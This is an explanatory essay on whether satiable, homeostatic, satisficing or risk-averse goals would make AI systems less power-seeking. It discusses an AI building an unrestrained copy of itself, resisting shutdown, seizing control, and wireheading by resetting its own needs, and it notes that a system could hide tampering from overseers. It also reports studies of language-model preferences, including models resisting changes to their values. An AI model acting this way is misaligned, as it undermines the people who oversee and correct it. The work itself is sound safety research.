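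One reader of Pihlakas's proposal gave a concrete version of this objection. An AI wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds every action slightly unpleasant, so it doesn't bother to build a fortress around the bin. But it can rent computing power and run a copy of itself without the part that makes effort unpleasant. The copy works tirelessly to protect the paperclips. Giving the original AI other goals would not prevent this, because it could pursue them while the copy built the fortress.

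Pihlakas agrees that this could happen but argues that it would have drawbacks for the AI. He says people would hold the original responsible for whatever the copy did, which is reassuring only as long as people can punish the original. His stronger reply is that a copy that cared only about paperclips might use up electricity or materials that the original needed for something else. An agent with many needs therefore has a reason to build helpers that respect all those needs, although this protects people only if human welfare is one of them.

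A satisficer has no particular reason to build the helper, but building it is one of many plans that are good enough, and the agent might pick any of them. To rule out that plan, designers would have to penalize large-scale optimization itself, which is hard to define because small, ordinary actions, such as starting another program, can lead to it.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a further reason for pessimism on the *If Anyone Builds It* website. They expect that training an AI to be lazy would change it only superficially, and that the change would fail by the time the AI was capable enough to cure cancer. In their view, a planner that pushes the world in some direction has a simpler and more stable structure than one that pushes only a little and never builds anything that pushes harder. They call this a recurring lesson of research on the problem, but it is still a prediction about what training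 will produce. They also doubt that companies would try to make lazy AIs, because hard-working ones are more profitable.

### Agents that do not maximize

The power-seeking theorems apply to some agents that settle for less than the best. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a simplified game of Pac-Man that ends when a ghost kills Pac-Man, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. The three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 points, which can be assigned in six ways. A maximizer avoids the ghost in four of them.

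A satisficer with a threshold of 3 points picks at random between the endings worth 10 and 5. In two of the six orders, the ghost is worth 0, and the satisficer always avoids it. In the other four, it chooses between the ghost and a fruit, and avoids the ghost half the time. Across all six orders, it survives two-thirds of the time on average, as often as the maximizer.

Satisficing therefore does not remove the tendency to keep options open. But an agent that picked one of the three endings at random, without considering their value, would also survive two-thirds of the time. Turner and Tadepalli include such an agent among their examples, along with one that seeks the worst available outcome. Their result gives no reason to think a satisficer is safe, but it is also weak evidence that one would struggle for power.

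One of their theorems covers every agent whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of its options. A designer can build an agent that the theorem doesn't cover by making its choices depend on something else as well. For example, the agent could choose the good-enough plan that changes its surroundings least, though the designer would then have to specify what counts as a change.

#### Quantilizers

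Jessica Taylor proposed a different kind of limit, the quantilizer. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the problem she wanted to solve with a machine that is told to win money on the stock market and might pursue profit even if that caused a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a set of actions with a probability for each, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random according to their original probabilities.

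Suppose people might propose any of a thousand plans, all equally likely, and one of them is catastrophic. With q at 10%, the quantilizer picks at random from the hundred plans with the highest scores. Even if the catastrophic plan scores highest, the quantilizer picks it only 1% of the time, whereas a maximizer would always pick it. In general, a quantilizer takes any given action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains Taylor's proof that no other rule achieves a higher expected utility within such a limit.

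*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a quantilizer's choice of plan to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. But the paper also raises the question of where a trustworthy heap would come from. If the plans come from people, the quantilizer can do little that a person would not have thought of. The risk also accumulates. An agent that takes a 1% risk of catastrophe on each of a hundred independent choices has a 63% chance of at least one.

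Turner and Tadepalli prove that quantilizers also tend to keep options open, but they assume a base distribution that makes every option equally likely. People favour some options over others, so the result may not apply to a quantilizer based on human behaviour.

Another obstacle, according to the Google DeepMind report, is that limiting how strongly a system optimizes would restrict its planning everywhere, including where planning is harmless. The report says the gain in safety probably would not justify this restriction. It is also unclear how to train a quantilizer, and someone who co-wrote a rival proposal called this an open problem in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter.

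#### Agents with aspirations

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), Jobst Heitzig and colleagues replace maximization with aspirations, so that an agent aims for acceptable expected results on several measures at once. For example, a factory robot should make between 90 and 110 paperclips and use between 10 and 20 units of electricity. Many plans might satisfy both conditions, so designers can favour the least disruptive ones.

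This is close to Cannon's picture of a body that keeps its blood sugar within a range. But because the goal is stated "in expectation", a plan can meet it without ever producing a number within the range. For example, a plan with equal chances of producing no paperclips and 200 paperclips has an expected result of 100. To rule out such plans, a designer would also have to limit how widely the results could vary.

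### Giving an AI what it cheaply wants

If an agent is less likely to rebel when cooperation already gives it most of what it wants, developers could try to make cooperation that rewarding. The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research proposed this in 2026 in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*. The proposal covers preferences that developers did not intend but could easily satisfy. The main example is an AI that wants high scores from whatever grades its work. Developers could give it a perfect score after every task unless they caught it undermining their control. The proposal compares such preferences to hunger. Most people would steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure that they don't have to.

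The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a task of the kind that the AI normally does, and fix a neutral outcome, such as no payment, for cases in which developers catch it misbehaving.
2. Decide how fully to satisfy the AI, for example 99%.
3. Offer it real choices between a guaranteed payment and a 99% chance of the cheap thing it wants most. Adjust the payment until the AI is roughly indifferent.
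4. Repeat this with other tasks to find out how the payment should vary.
5. In normal use, give the AI the payment whenever it appears to cooperate, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.

If all its unintended wants took few resources to satisfy, the AI would gain by seizing control only if its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times its confidence that developers would keep their promise. That threshold is about 95% if the AI is 96% confident, and slightly below 50% if it is 50% confident. Trust is difficult to establish because developers control most of what an AI sees and could plant false beliefs in it.

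The proposal might also make an AI more useful. A hungry dog obeys a trainer who controls the food, but is less helpful when the trainer is out of sight or a bag of dog food has spilled nearby. An AI that wants high scores may likewise be less helpful when it does safety research that nobody can check properly. If it already has its score, other motives, such as wanting to help, could have more influence on its work.

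Redwood Research lists several drawbacks. The most serious is that the AI might also have a hidden, ambitious goal. If 90% of its motivation is to get high scores and 10% is to gain long-term power, satisfying the first frees it to concentrate on the second, although it could still lose the high scores by rebelling. The proposal also stops working once an AI is confident that a rebellion would succeed, and an overconfident AI might rebel too soon.

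A satisfied AI might put in less effort, for example giving up after its code has failed a test ten times. Developers could train it to keep trying, but this might teach it to want more than they can easily provide. Developers would also see fewer natural examples of misbehaviour to learn from, and might dismiss a sign of danger as a harmless quirk.

Finding out what an AI wants is hard too. The proposal's author tried a simple version of the test on Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. It denied having lasting wants of this kind, but in one of two trials it chose a $50 donation to charity over a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model may have had no such wants, or training may have taught it to deny them.

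#### Diminishing returns without satiation

An AI that never has enough can also be cheap to satisfy. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill suggest training AI systems to value additional resources less and less. In their main example, an AI with w dollars has this utility:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The AI's utility is 0.63 with $100, 0.98 with $394, and practically 1 with all the resources in the universe. Suppose it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and believes that people are 51% likely to pay it as promised. A promise of about $394 makes cooperating slightly better, because a 51% chance of that payment has a slightly higher expected utility than a 50% chance of the universe. Spread over time, that is around ten cents a day. An AI that valued every unit of resources equally would want more than half the universe in return for cooperating.

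This AI's goal is not satiable, because more money is always better for it. But the AI is cheap to satisfy, because it values the first few hundred dollars almost as much as everything else combined. A goal can therefore weaken the incentive to seek power even if it is not satiable.

Thornley and MacAskill also partly answer the objection that an AI would change itself. Their AI maximizes expected utility and satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, so it has no inconsistency to repair. But an AI that cared about the total number of paperclips might want control to make that number more predictable. They calculate that this motive is weak and that slightly higher payments would outweigh it. Like Redwood Research, they accept that payment won't restrain an AI that is almost certain to win.

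Current systems are far from this ideal. According to *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 give up about 5% of a gamble's expected value for certainty when the stakes are low, and roughly 15% when the stakes reach $10 million. The AI in Thornley and MacAskill's example would accept about $70 in place of an even chance of $10 million. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that training a model's character can make it more risk-averse in unfamiliar situations. The models were fairly small, and the study leaves open whether their preferences are coherent enough for anyone to buy their cooperation.

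### Survival as a means and as a need

The paperclip machine's survival is only a means to making paperclips. If its developers offer to replace it with a machine that will make even more, it has a reason to accept, since its goal does not mention itself. But for an agent built like an organism, part of the goal is to keep its own body within limits, and a replacement with a different body would not achieve that. Such an agent could resist shutdown more directly, even if it had no other plans.

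The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Eric Elmoznino warned about both kinds of agent in *Science* in 2025. They worried that people who believe AI systems are conscious might give them living things' goal of self-preservation. They argued that an AI that maximizes any objective involving self-preservation, "either as a direct or an instrumental goal", is likely to make sure humans can never turn it off. An intelligent enough AI of this kind would try to control humans or get rid of them.

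*On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*, a reply on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, agrees that powerful agents with a goal of self-preservation could be dangerous but considers the inference hasty, because some forms of self-preservation are not dangerous. An agent might reasonably have a limited version of the goal if its other goals were well aligned with ours and its abilities were modest. Survival can also be one need among several, as it is for the many animals that risk their lives for food or their young.

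An organism-like agent's resistance to shutdown also depends on how its designers score being switched off. Total reward in Keramati and Gutkin's model cannot exceed the current drive, so an agent at its set point cannot expect a positive total however long it runs. If shutdown only stops further reward from accumulating, this agent loses nothing by it. A hungry agent with a drive of 40 could still gain up to 40, so it has a reason to stay on until it has eaten. If the designers instead treat shutdown as the death of the body, with every regulated quantity far outside its limits, even an agent at its set point would lose a great deal. Pihlakas's expectation that homeostatic agents will be easy to interrupt is reasonable for the first design but not for the second.

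Threatening such an agent could make it more likely to try to escape. If it expects its developers to destroy it whatever it does, it gains almost nothing by cooperating, and even a small chance of escape is worth taking. The reply to Bengio and Elmoznino similarly warns that denying a misaligned system any right to survive could make it less willing to cooperate.

Developers could instead promise to store a system's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, after they stop using it. This would be cheap, but Redwood Research points out that its procedure could not measure how much the system valued the promise. The procedure requires developers to make and honour many separate offers, and whether they keep the weights is a single yes-or-no outcome.

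## Experiments with artificial agents that have needs

Bengio and Elmoznino warned against giving AI systems the goal of self-preservation that living things have. Some consciousness scientists, including Damasio, want to build machines with this goal and expect it to make them safer. Such machines may be a long way off. But several researchers have tested parts of the proposal by training simple simulated agents to look after their own needs.

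### Machines that can come to harm

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) point out that engineers often think of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, a definition that doesn't specify whose goals they are. They think an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have its own goal of preserving itself. Drawing on recent work with soft materials, they propose robots that keep their internal states within limits, as bodies do. For example, a robot with a soft skin full of sensors could detect a tear or a leak. Nerdist quotes them as saying that they start by making the robot vulnerable instead of adding armour or processing power.

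Man and Damasio expect a robot with something at stake to cope better with situations its designers did not foresee. In a passage that the Genetic Literacy Project reproduces, they add that the robot would discover its basic goals and values for itself. This might make the robot more adaptable, but its designers would not choose those values.

A post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019), objects that Man and Damasio's proposal would give AI a survival instinct, when the lack of one was one reason not to fear AI. Man and Damasio think a very intelligent robot with feelings would not be dangerous if it also knew about the feelings of others, and they suggest two rules for robots, "feel good" and "feel empathy".

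Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), including Man and Damasio, went further in *Preventing antisocial robots*. They argue that existing work on artificial empathy encourages sociopathic behaviour because it teaches machines to recognize emotions and respond suitably but leaves out feeling. They conclude that preventing such behaviour requires AI that is both vulnerable and fully empathic. Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, describes how this might work. Developers would program an AI to treat certain internal variables as its health and keep them balanced, which bad actions would disrupt and good ones would support. Damasio has a US patent on the idea. But somebody would still have to decide which actions count as bad, so the design does not avoid the problem of specifying what we want.

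A later paper, *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025), argues that concern for others could develop out of an agent's concern for itself. An agent that can die and wants to live for a long time has a reason to maximize its "empowerment", which is roughly how much its actions can influence the variety of future states. A dead agent has no empowerment. Other agents can help a living agent reach futures it could not reach alone, so it has a reason to protect them. The paper also predicts that such an agent would avoid drastic, irreversible actions, because these could leave it with fewer options.

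Empowerment is very similar to what Turner and colleagues call power. The agent's bodily needs may be satiable, but no amount of control over its future is obviously enough, so an agent built like an organism could behave like the machines in the classic arguments about AI risk. It would also have a reason to protect people only while they were useful to it. Christov-Moore and Juliani's group acknowledge that an agent that wants to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but they think an agent that could reshape the world without any stake in it may be more dangerous.

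### Behaving well and feeling

These proposals combine a claim about behaviour with a claim about experience, and either could be true without the other. A robot might feel nothing but still help people because of how its designers defined its reward. Another might suffer when its battery ran low and still be ruthless, since people can suffer and be ruthless too.

Man and Damasio say only that their machines would have "equivalents to feeling". In *Does Consciousness Require a Body?*, an interview in the magazine Nautilus, Damasio says that a robot can be vulnerable, since someone could take an axe to it, but not in the same way as a body that grows, declines and dies. The experiments that follow measure only behaviour, but they could still count against one part of the 2023 argument. If a simple program without feelings can learn to look after another agent, feeling is not necessary for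 that kind of good behaviour.

### Learning to balance two nutrients

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated four-legged animal with eight motorized joints to keep its levels of two invented nutrients near their set points. "Deep" means that the learner is a neural network with several layers. The animal lived in a walled field with ten red and ten blue balls of food, and each colour supplied one of the nutrients. Both nutrient levels fell steadily, and a ball supplied enough of its nutrient for about 33 seconds of simulated time. If either level rose or fell too far from its set point, the animal died.

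The reward was the reduction in drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, minus small penalties for tilting over and for effort. It had no explicit term for walking or food. After about 150 million training steps, the animal could walk to whichever food it lacked.

Yoshida and colleagues then tested how the animals coped with food that could not satisfy both needs. Biologists have studied this problem in locusts and other animals by offering them a single food with the wrong mixture of nutrients. Suppose an animal needs 10 units of each nutrient, but its only food contains four units of red for every unit of blue. Biologists have described three ways to compromise:

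| Rule | What the animal does | Red eaten | Blue eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance | Gets as near as possible to the target, measured in a straight line | 11.8 | 2.9 |
| Equal distance | Overshoots one target by as much as it falls short of the other | 16 | 4 |
| No interaction | Meets its target for blue and ignores red | 40 | 10 |

The simulated animals reproduced all three patterns with the same reward function, depending on how their bodies processed food. For example, animals whose bodies could convert a surplus of one nutrient into the other followed the equal-distance rule. Yoshida and colleagues also moved the animals from the first rule towards the third by weighting the blue nutrient up to 16 times as heavily as the red one in the drive. So a designer can adjust how an agent compromises between its needs, and the agent can follow any of these rules while maximizing a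 single number.

The artificial animals did not match real ones perfectly. When the food contained mostly red nutrient, animals that should have followed the closest-distance rule ate too much. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the animals had learned to go for blue balls when they were short of blue nutrient, and kept doing so in the test even though blue and red balls now contained the same mixture. The averages also leave out animals that died during the test, so they describe only the more successful ones.

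### Simple worlds that defeat standard learners

Pihlakas, who proposed homeostatic goals as a safety measure, has tested whether ordinary learning methods can handle them. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) describes eight main tests, which he began developing with Joel Pyykkö, and a simpler warm-up. Each takes place on a five-by-five grid, where an agent can encounter things such as food, water, gold and predators. In the homeostasis test, the agent gains points by eating and loses points whenever its food level is too low or too high.

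Pihlakas trained three standard algorithms, each with three kinds of neural network, for about a million steps at a time and repeated this 100 times. For comparison, he also tested an agent that moved at random and one that followed rules he had written by hand. These were the average scores when the map changed from one episode to the next:

| Test | Random agent | Best trained agent | Hand-written rules |
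|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.90 |
| Keep food within a range | −90.75 | −90.68 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and water within a range | −181.76 | −182.10 | 16.12 |
| Share one food source with another agent | −87.45 | −81.79 | 41.50 |

When the task was to eat as much as possible, the best trained agent did almost as well as the hand-written rules. But when it had to stop eating at the right time, it did no better than an agent moving at random. An older language model, GPT-4o-mini, also failed the food test in a single trial. Training and testing on one unchanging map only slightly improved the best score for keeping food within a range, to −72.91.

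The hand-written rules show that the task is easy for an agent that knows what to do, so the difficulty is in learning it. Standard methods can learn homeostasis, since Yoshida and colleagues succeeded with one of the same algorithms. But their animal trained for about 150 times as many steps, and its reward for each meal was the improvement in its condition. Either difference might explain the better result. Pihlakas's scores show that an agent given a satiable goal will not necessarily learn to be satisfied.

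### When one agent's need becomes another's

Man and Damasio intend empathy to keep their machines safe, and Man has since tested a simple form of empathy. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) modelled their first experiment on capuchin monkeys, which sometimes pass food through a mesh to a neighbour that has none.

In the simulation, one agent has food and its partner does not. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At every step, high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low, and it then stays low until the agent eats. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps. At each step, the agent with the food chooses only whether to eat it or pass it to its partner.

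Yoshida and Man compared four versions of this agent. The first had only its own need. The second could also see its partner's energy level. The third could not see this level, but its partner's need counted towards its own drive at half weight:

drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

The fourth version could see its partner's energy level and had the combined drive. Yoshida and Man trained each version 20 times. The first two versions did not learn to share, so the runs stayed short. The third passed food very often, apparently overfeeding its partner because it could not tell when its partner needed food. The fourth was more likely to pass food when its partner's energy was low.

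The second version failed because passing the food never raises an agent's own energy. An agent whose reward depends only on its own energy therefore has no reason to help and should always eat, even if it can see that its partner is starving. The partner's death would end the run for both of them, but the reward includes no penalty for that.

The same pattern appeared in two larger environments. In one, both agents could move around a field, but at every step each had a small chance of an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. They still did not learn to share without the combined drive. This is weak evidence against the idea that shared vulnerability leads to care, although agents that planned better might have seen the benefit of keeping a potential rescuer alive.

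In the experiments described so far, the agent received information about its partner's state directly from the simulation. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, made this more realistic by giving each agent an "expression", much as a face may show pain. The expression was a set of five numbers that depended on the agent's internal state. An agent learned to infer its own state from its own expression, then used what it had learned to infer its partner's state. In an environment where the agent had to carry food across a row of squares, pairs survived for about 2,100 to 2,800 steps with the combined drive and about 350 without it.

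This worked because both agents produced expressions in exactly the same way. A robot and a person would produce them differently, so a robot that read our faces by analogy with its own states could be badly wrong. Surprisingly, agents that had the combined drive but had never learned to read expressions still kept their partners alive for more than 1,000 steps on average, which Yoshida and Man cannot yet fully explain.

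Christov-Moore and Juliani's group cite the 2024 experiments to support their theory. They also describe another simulation, in which an agent gave up some of its freedom of action so that a "pet" could move around more. In both cases, though, the designers had made the other agent part of what the first was trying to regulate or keep varied. The experiments are good evidence that an agent will help if we build another's welfare into its objective, but not that needs or mortality will lead an agent to adopt such an objective on its own. They also give no reason to think the agents felt anything, so they count against the claim that only a feeling machine can learn to help.

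An agent with a combined drive may also be able to reduce it without helping its partner. If it judges the partner's need from an expression, changing the expression would reduce the drive as effectively as feeding the partner would. Yoshida and Man's agents had no way to change the expression directly.

### An agent that can reset its own needs

Researchers call this kind of shortcut wireheading. A wireheading agent tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. Metoyer gave agents an easy way to wirehead.

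The main task took place in a small grid with two rooms. The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It earned up to 1 point, with a higher score for finishing sooner. It also had three needs that grew over time and eased when it behaved usefully. Seeing a new view partly relieved the need to explore. Picking up an object relieved the need to grasp, and opening or closing a door relieved the need to open. The agent earned extra reward for reducing its drive.

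Metoyer trained 160 agents, and for 80 of them, one of the seven actions reset all three needs to zero. He also varied how fast the needs grew and whether the learning algorithm rescaled its feedback within each batch of experience. Of the 80 agents without the reset, 71 learned to solve the task, compared with only 2 of the 80 with it. In a second task, which involved finding a key and a ball, all 20 agents without the reset succeeded and none of the 20 with it did.

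The trained agents earned a reward of about 0.7, less than half of what they could have earned. Because total relief was capped at the starting drive, an agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75, however often it reset its needs. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the first task and found that, on every one, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by using the reset once or twice and still going to the goal. The best policy would have tampered a little and then solved the task, so the fault lay in what the agents learned, not in the reward function.

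This calculation assumes that the agent can see the whole layout, whereas the trained agents saw only part of it at a time. But the agents without the reset had the same limited view, and most of them solved the task. An agent with the reset could have ignored it and behaved the same way.

The agents that failed were still choosing almost at random at the end of training, so they weren't compulsively pursuing one thing either. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about one episode in six, and some used the reset less often than they would have by chance.

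Metoyer suggests an explanation but has not tested it. An untrained agent acting at random uses the reset about 91 times in a full-length episode, which is enough to keep its needs low and collect most of the available relief. It rarely reaches the goal by accident, and the frequent small rewards for relief may obscure the occasional large reward for reaching it.

#### Charging for the reset

Metoyer then subtracted a fixed number of points each time the agent used the reset. This table covers the setting in which needs grew slowly and the algorithm rescaled its feedback:

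| Cost of each reset | Agents that solved the task | Typical share of steps spent on the reset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

A penalty of 0.1 per press was enough to restore the task in every run, although the agents learned more slowly than without the reset. Metoyer had predicted that they would keep tampering at this penalty. Of the 23 hypotheses made in advance, this was one of 9 that failed, and the paper reports them all.

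Needs helped in this setting as long as the agent could not tamper with them. With the task reward alone, 11 of 20 agents solved the task. With the three needs added, all 20 did, but with the reset added as well, only 1 did. Much of the benefit seems to have come from rewarding the agent for picking up the key and opening the door, which are steps towards the solution.

Agents could also go wrong without a reset. When needs grew faster, many agents repeatedly picked up and dropped the key, including 18 of 20 at one of the faster rates. This relieved the need to grasp, but the other two needs stayed close to their maximum, and in the recorded cases the agents' total reward from relief was negative. They had learned a habit that the reward did not favour. The habit did not persist in the second task, and it disappeared from the first task when the algorithm did not rescale its feedback.

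### Would more capable agents do better?

A better learner would probably avoid Metoyer's trap, because an agent that explored thoroughly or planned ahead should discover that solving the task earns more reward than failing. We therefore cannot assume that a highly capable system with satiable needs would abandon its work to keep resetting them. But the experiments are a counterexample to the general claim that a capped reward is safe from tampering.

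But greater capability would not completely remove the incentive to tamper, since even the best policy in Metoyer's task uses the reset when there is no penalty. This is harmless on a small grid, but outside a simulation, the people who run a system may want to prevent all tampering, which might give the system a reason to deceive them. The penalty of 0.1 worked because the environment applied it automatically to every press. Developers would have to notice real tampering before they could penalize it, and a capable system might learn to hide it.

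None of these agents could resist being switched off, gain power over people or build another agent to do its work, so the experiments do not test the main worries about self-preservation. Pihlakas plans to add some of these possibilities to his gridworlds. In one test, an agent would have to let its superiors change its goals. In another, it could take a better reward at another agent's expense. In a third, it could create either well-behaved helpers or helpers that optimize without restraint, and would have to learn to tell them apart.

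## Whether trained AI systems resemble either model

Yoshida's and Metoyer's simulated agents had needs because their designers wrote them into the reward. Developers train a language model to do well at several things in turn, without giving it a list of needs or a single top goal, such as Bostrom's example of making paperclips. They then have to test the model to find out what it tends to do.

### What training maximizes and what a model pursues

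Training adjusts a network's weights to raise a score, so the training process is a kind of maximizer, but the resulting model may not be one. When people use the model, its weights normally stay fixed and it receives no reward. It does what training has made it likely to do.

Suppose a company trains models to write programs and scores each program by running tests on it. One model might learn to aim for programs that work, another for programs that pass the tests, and another for whatever the user seems to want. As long as the tests are accurate, all three get the same score, so training does not favor one over the others. If a test contains a mistake, the model that aims to pass tests will write a faulty program in order to pass it.

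Developers usually train a language model in three stages, and each affects its goals differently. The first, pretraining, rewards accurate prediction of text by countless people who wanted different things. The model learns to continue text by any of them, with little pressure to adopt one person's goals as its own. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) say in *The Hot Mess of AI* that a language model is not an optimizer at this point, and that developers have to train it to act like one.

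Developers next train the language model on human feedback. People choose the better of two answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to get high scores from it. This favours answers that people approve of, most of which are helpful and harmless, though some may only be pleasing. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues warn in *Utility Engineering* (2025) against confusing the reward model with the language model's own values.

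Finally, developers set tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct result. Of the three stages, this one most strongly trains the model to pursue a goal through many steps, because an attempt that stops early gets no reward. It also does not reward anything the check leaves out, such as whether the model worked carefully.

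A language model has nothing like hunger. Its weights are stored in a file that stays the same whether a conversation goes well or badly, and no quantity inside the model has to stay within a range for it to continue existing. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, note that language models have neither bodily demands nor a survival instinct. A model could still learn to act as if it had needs, because the people whose writing it imitates have them. It could also resist shutdown because being shut down would prevent it from achieving some other goal.

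### Do language models have a utility function?

Mazeika and colleagues looked for consistent preferences in 23 language models. They drew pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had each model choose between them. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and then searched for utilities that would explain the answers. Each outcome has an average utility and a variance, so a model's answers to the same question can vary. If one outcome averages 3 and another averages 2, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first outcome 84% of the time.

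The largest models had cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1% of sets of three options. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of them. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

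Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were less willing to have their values changed, like Omohundro's chess robot, but they were also more averse to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force.

Mazeika and colleagues also measured how models valued different amounts of the same thing, and found that utility often rose with the logarithm of the amount. On such a curve, going from 10 saved lives to 20 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Each further life adds less than the one before, but utility has no upper limit. If this pattern holds beyond the amounts they tested, the goals it describes are open-ended, with steeply diminishing returns.

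#### Choices with consequences

How a model ranks options on a questionnaire may have no effect on what it does, just as people can have firm views about which of two cities is nicer without wanting to travel to either. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore required each of 20 models to carry out the tasks it chose.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting ten or twenty temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious work like this than for creative work like writing metaphors, and the difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They nearly always preferred questions that called for the kind of text they produce when free to write anything. As in Mazeika's study, more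 capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences.

The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. This feature lowered a question's rating by 310 Elo points, which means that a model would choose an otherwise similar question without it about 86% of the time. Avoiding such questions is a possible sign of reward-seeking, since we might expect it from a system that has learned to seek approval, but a model that had only learned not to upset people would do the same. Other preferences are harder to trace to the reward. Wang and colleagues point out that models avoid tedious tasks if they can, even though developers often reward them for doing such tasks.

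#### Offering a model what it prefers

If we promised the paperclip machine a million paperclips for the best essay in a competition, it would write the best essay it could. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) made similar offers to seven language models. They first repeated the questionnaire, and the resulting rankings predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other language models compared the work without knowing which outcome had been offered.

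| What differed between the two prompts | How often the work from the first prompt won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An added plea to do well, or none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist", or "a skilled essayist" (and so on for other tasks) | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models' own preferences made no reliable difference to their work. A plea to try hard had a large effect, so they could have done better. The prize did have some influence, since their work got worse when winning would fund something harmful. The most natural reading is that these models can rank outcomes when asked, but do not want them in a way that affects how hard they work. This is strong evidence against inferring that a model is a maximizer from its answers to a questionnaire. It is less informative about what a model would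 do if it could bring about a preferred outcome directly.

#### Improving an option should not make it lose

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that the preferences are so coherent. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. To test this, they took 100 statements from Mazeika's list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. Models then chose between each of the seven versions and the same 30 other statements. A model passes one of these tests if it never chooses a stronger version less often than a weaker one.

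Sixteen model versions passed 59.5% of the tests on average, with scores from 10.1% to 80.1%. In direct comparisons, the models picked the higher of two rungs about 97% of the time, so they could tell which rungs were better. A model could therefore prefer A to B and the improved A to A, yet prefer B to the improved A. Omohundro's traveller lost $300 by going round a circle of preferences like this one.

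The overall trend was usually upward, but the test is strict and counts one small dip anywhere on a ladder as a failure. Slight fluctuations often change the order of neighbouring rungs, which are close in value, but rarely change the order of three outcomes picked at random, which tend to be far apart. This may explain why Mazeika and colleagues found so few cycles.

Ajayi and colleagues did not find that coherence grows steadily with size. Without extended reasoning, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 25.3% of the tests, the middle version 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised these scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but it lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%. A version of GLM-4.5 that had only been pretrained scored lowest, at 10.1%. Later training may therefore make preferences more orderly, although Ajayi and colleagues had to measure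 that version's choices differently.

### Mistakes that serve no goal

A capable system with the wrong goal should make mistakes that consistently point in one direction. Hägele and colleagues tested whether this is how models fail. They put the same question to a model many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error consists of bias, which stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question has only bias. If its wrong answers are spread over all the options, most of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. If bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, incoherence is 75%.

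They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. This was partly because models reason longer about hard questions, but even on a single science question, a model's longer attempts were more incoherent than its shorter ones, although about equally accurate. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than those of smaller ones on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

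In a further experiment, networks were trained to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. This comes close to training a network to be a maximizer. As the networks got larger, they improved faster at heading for the lowest point than at following a steady path to it.

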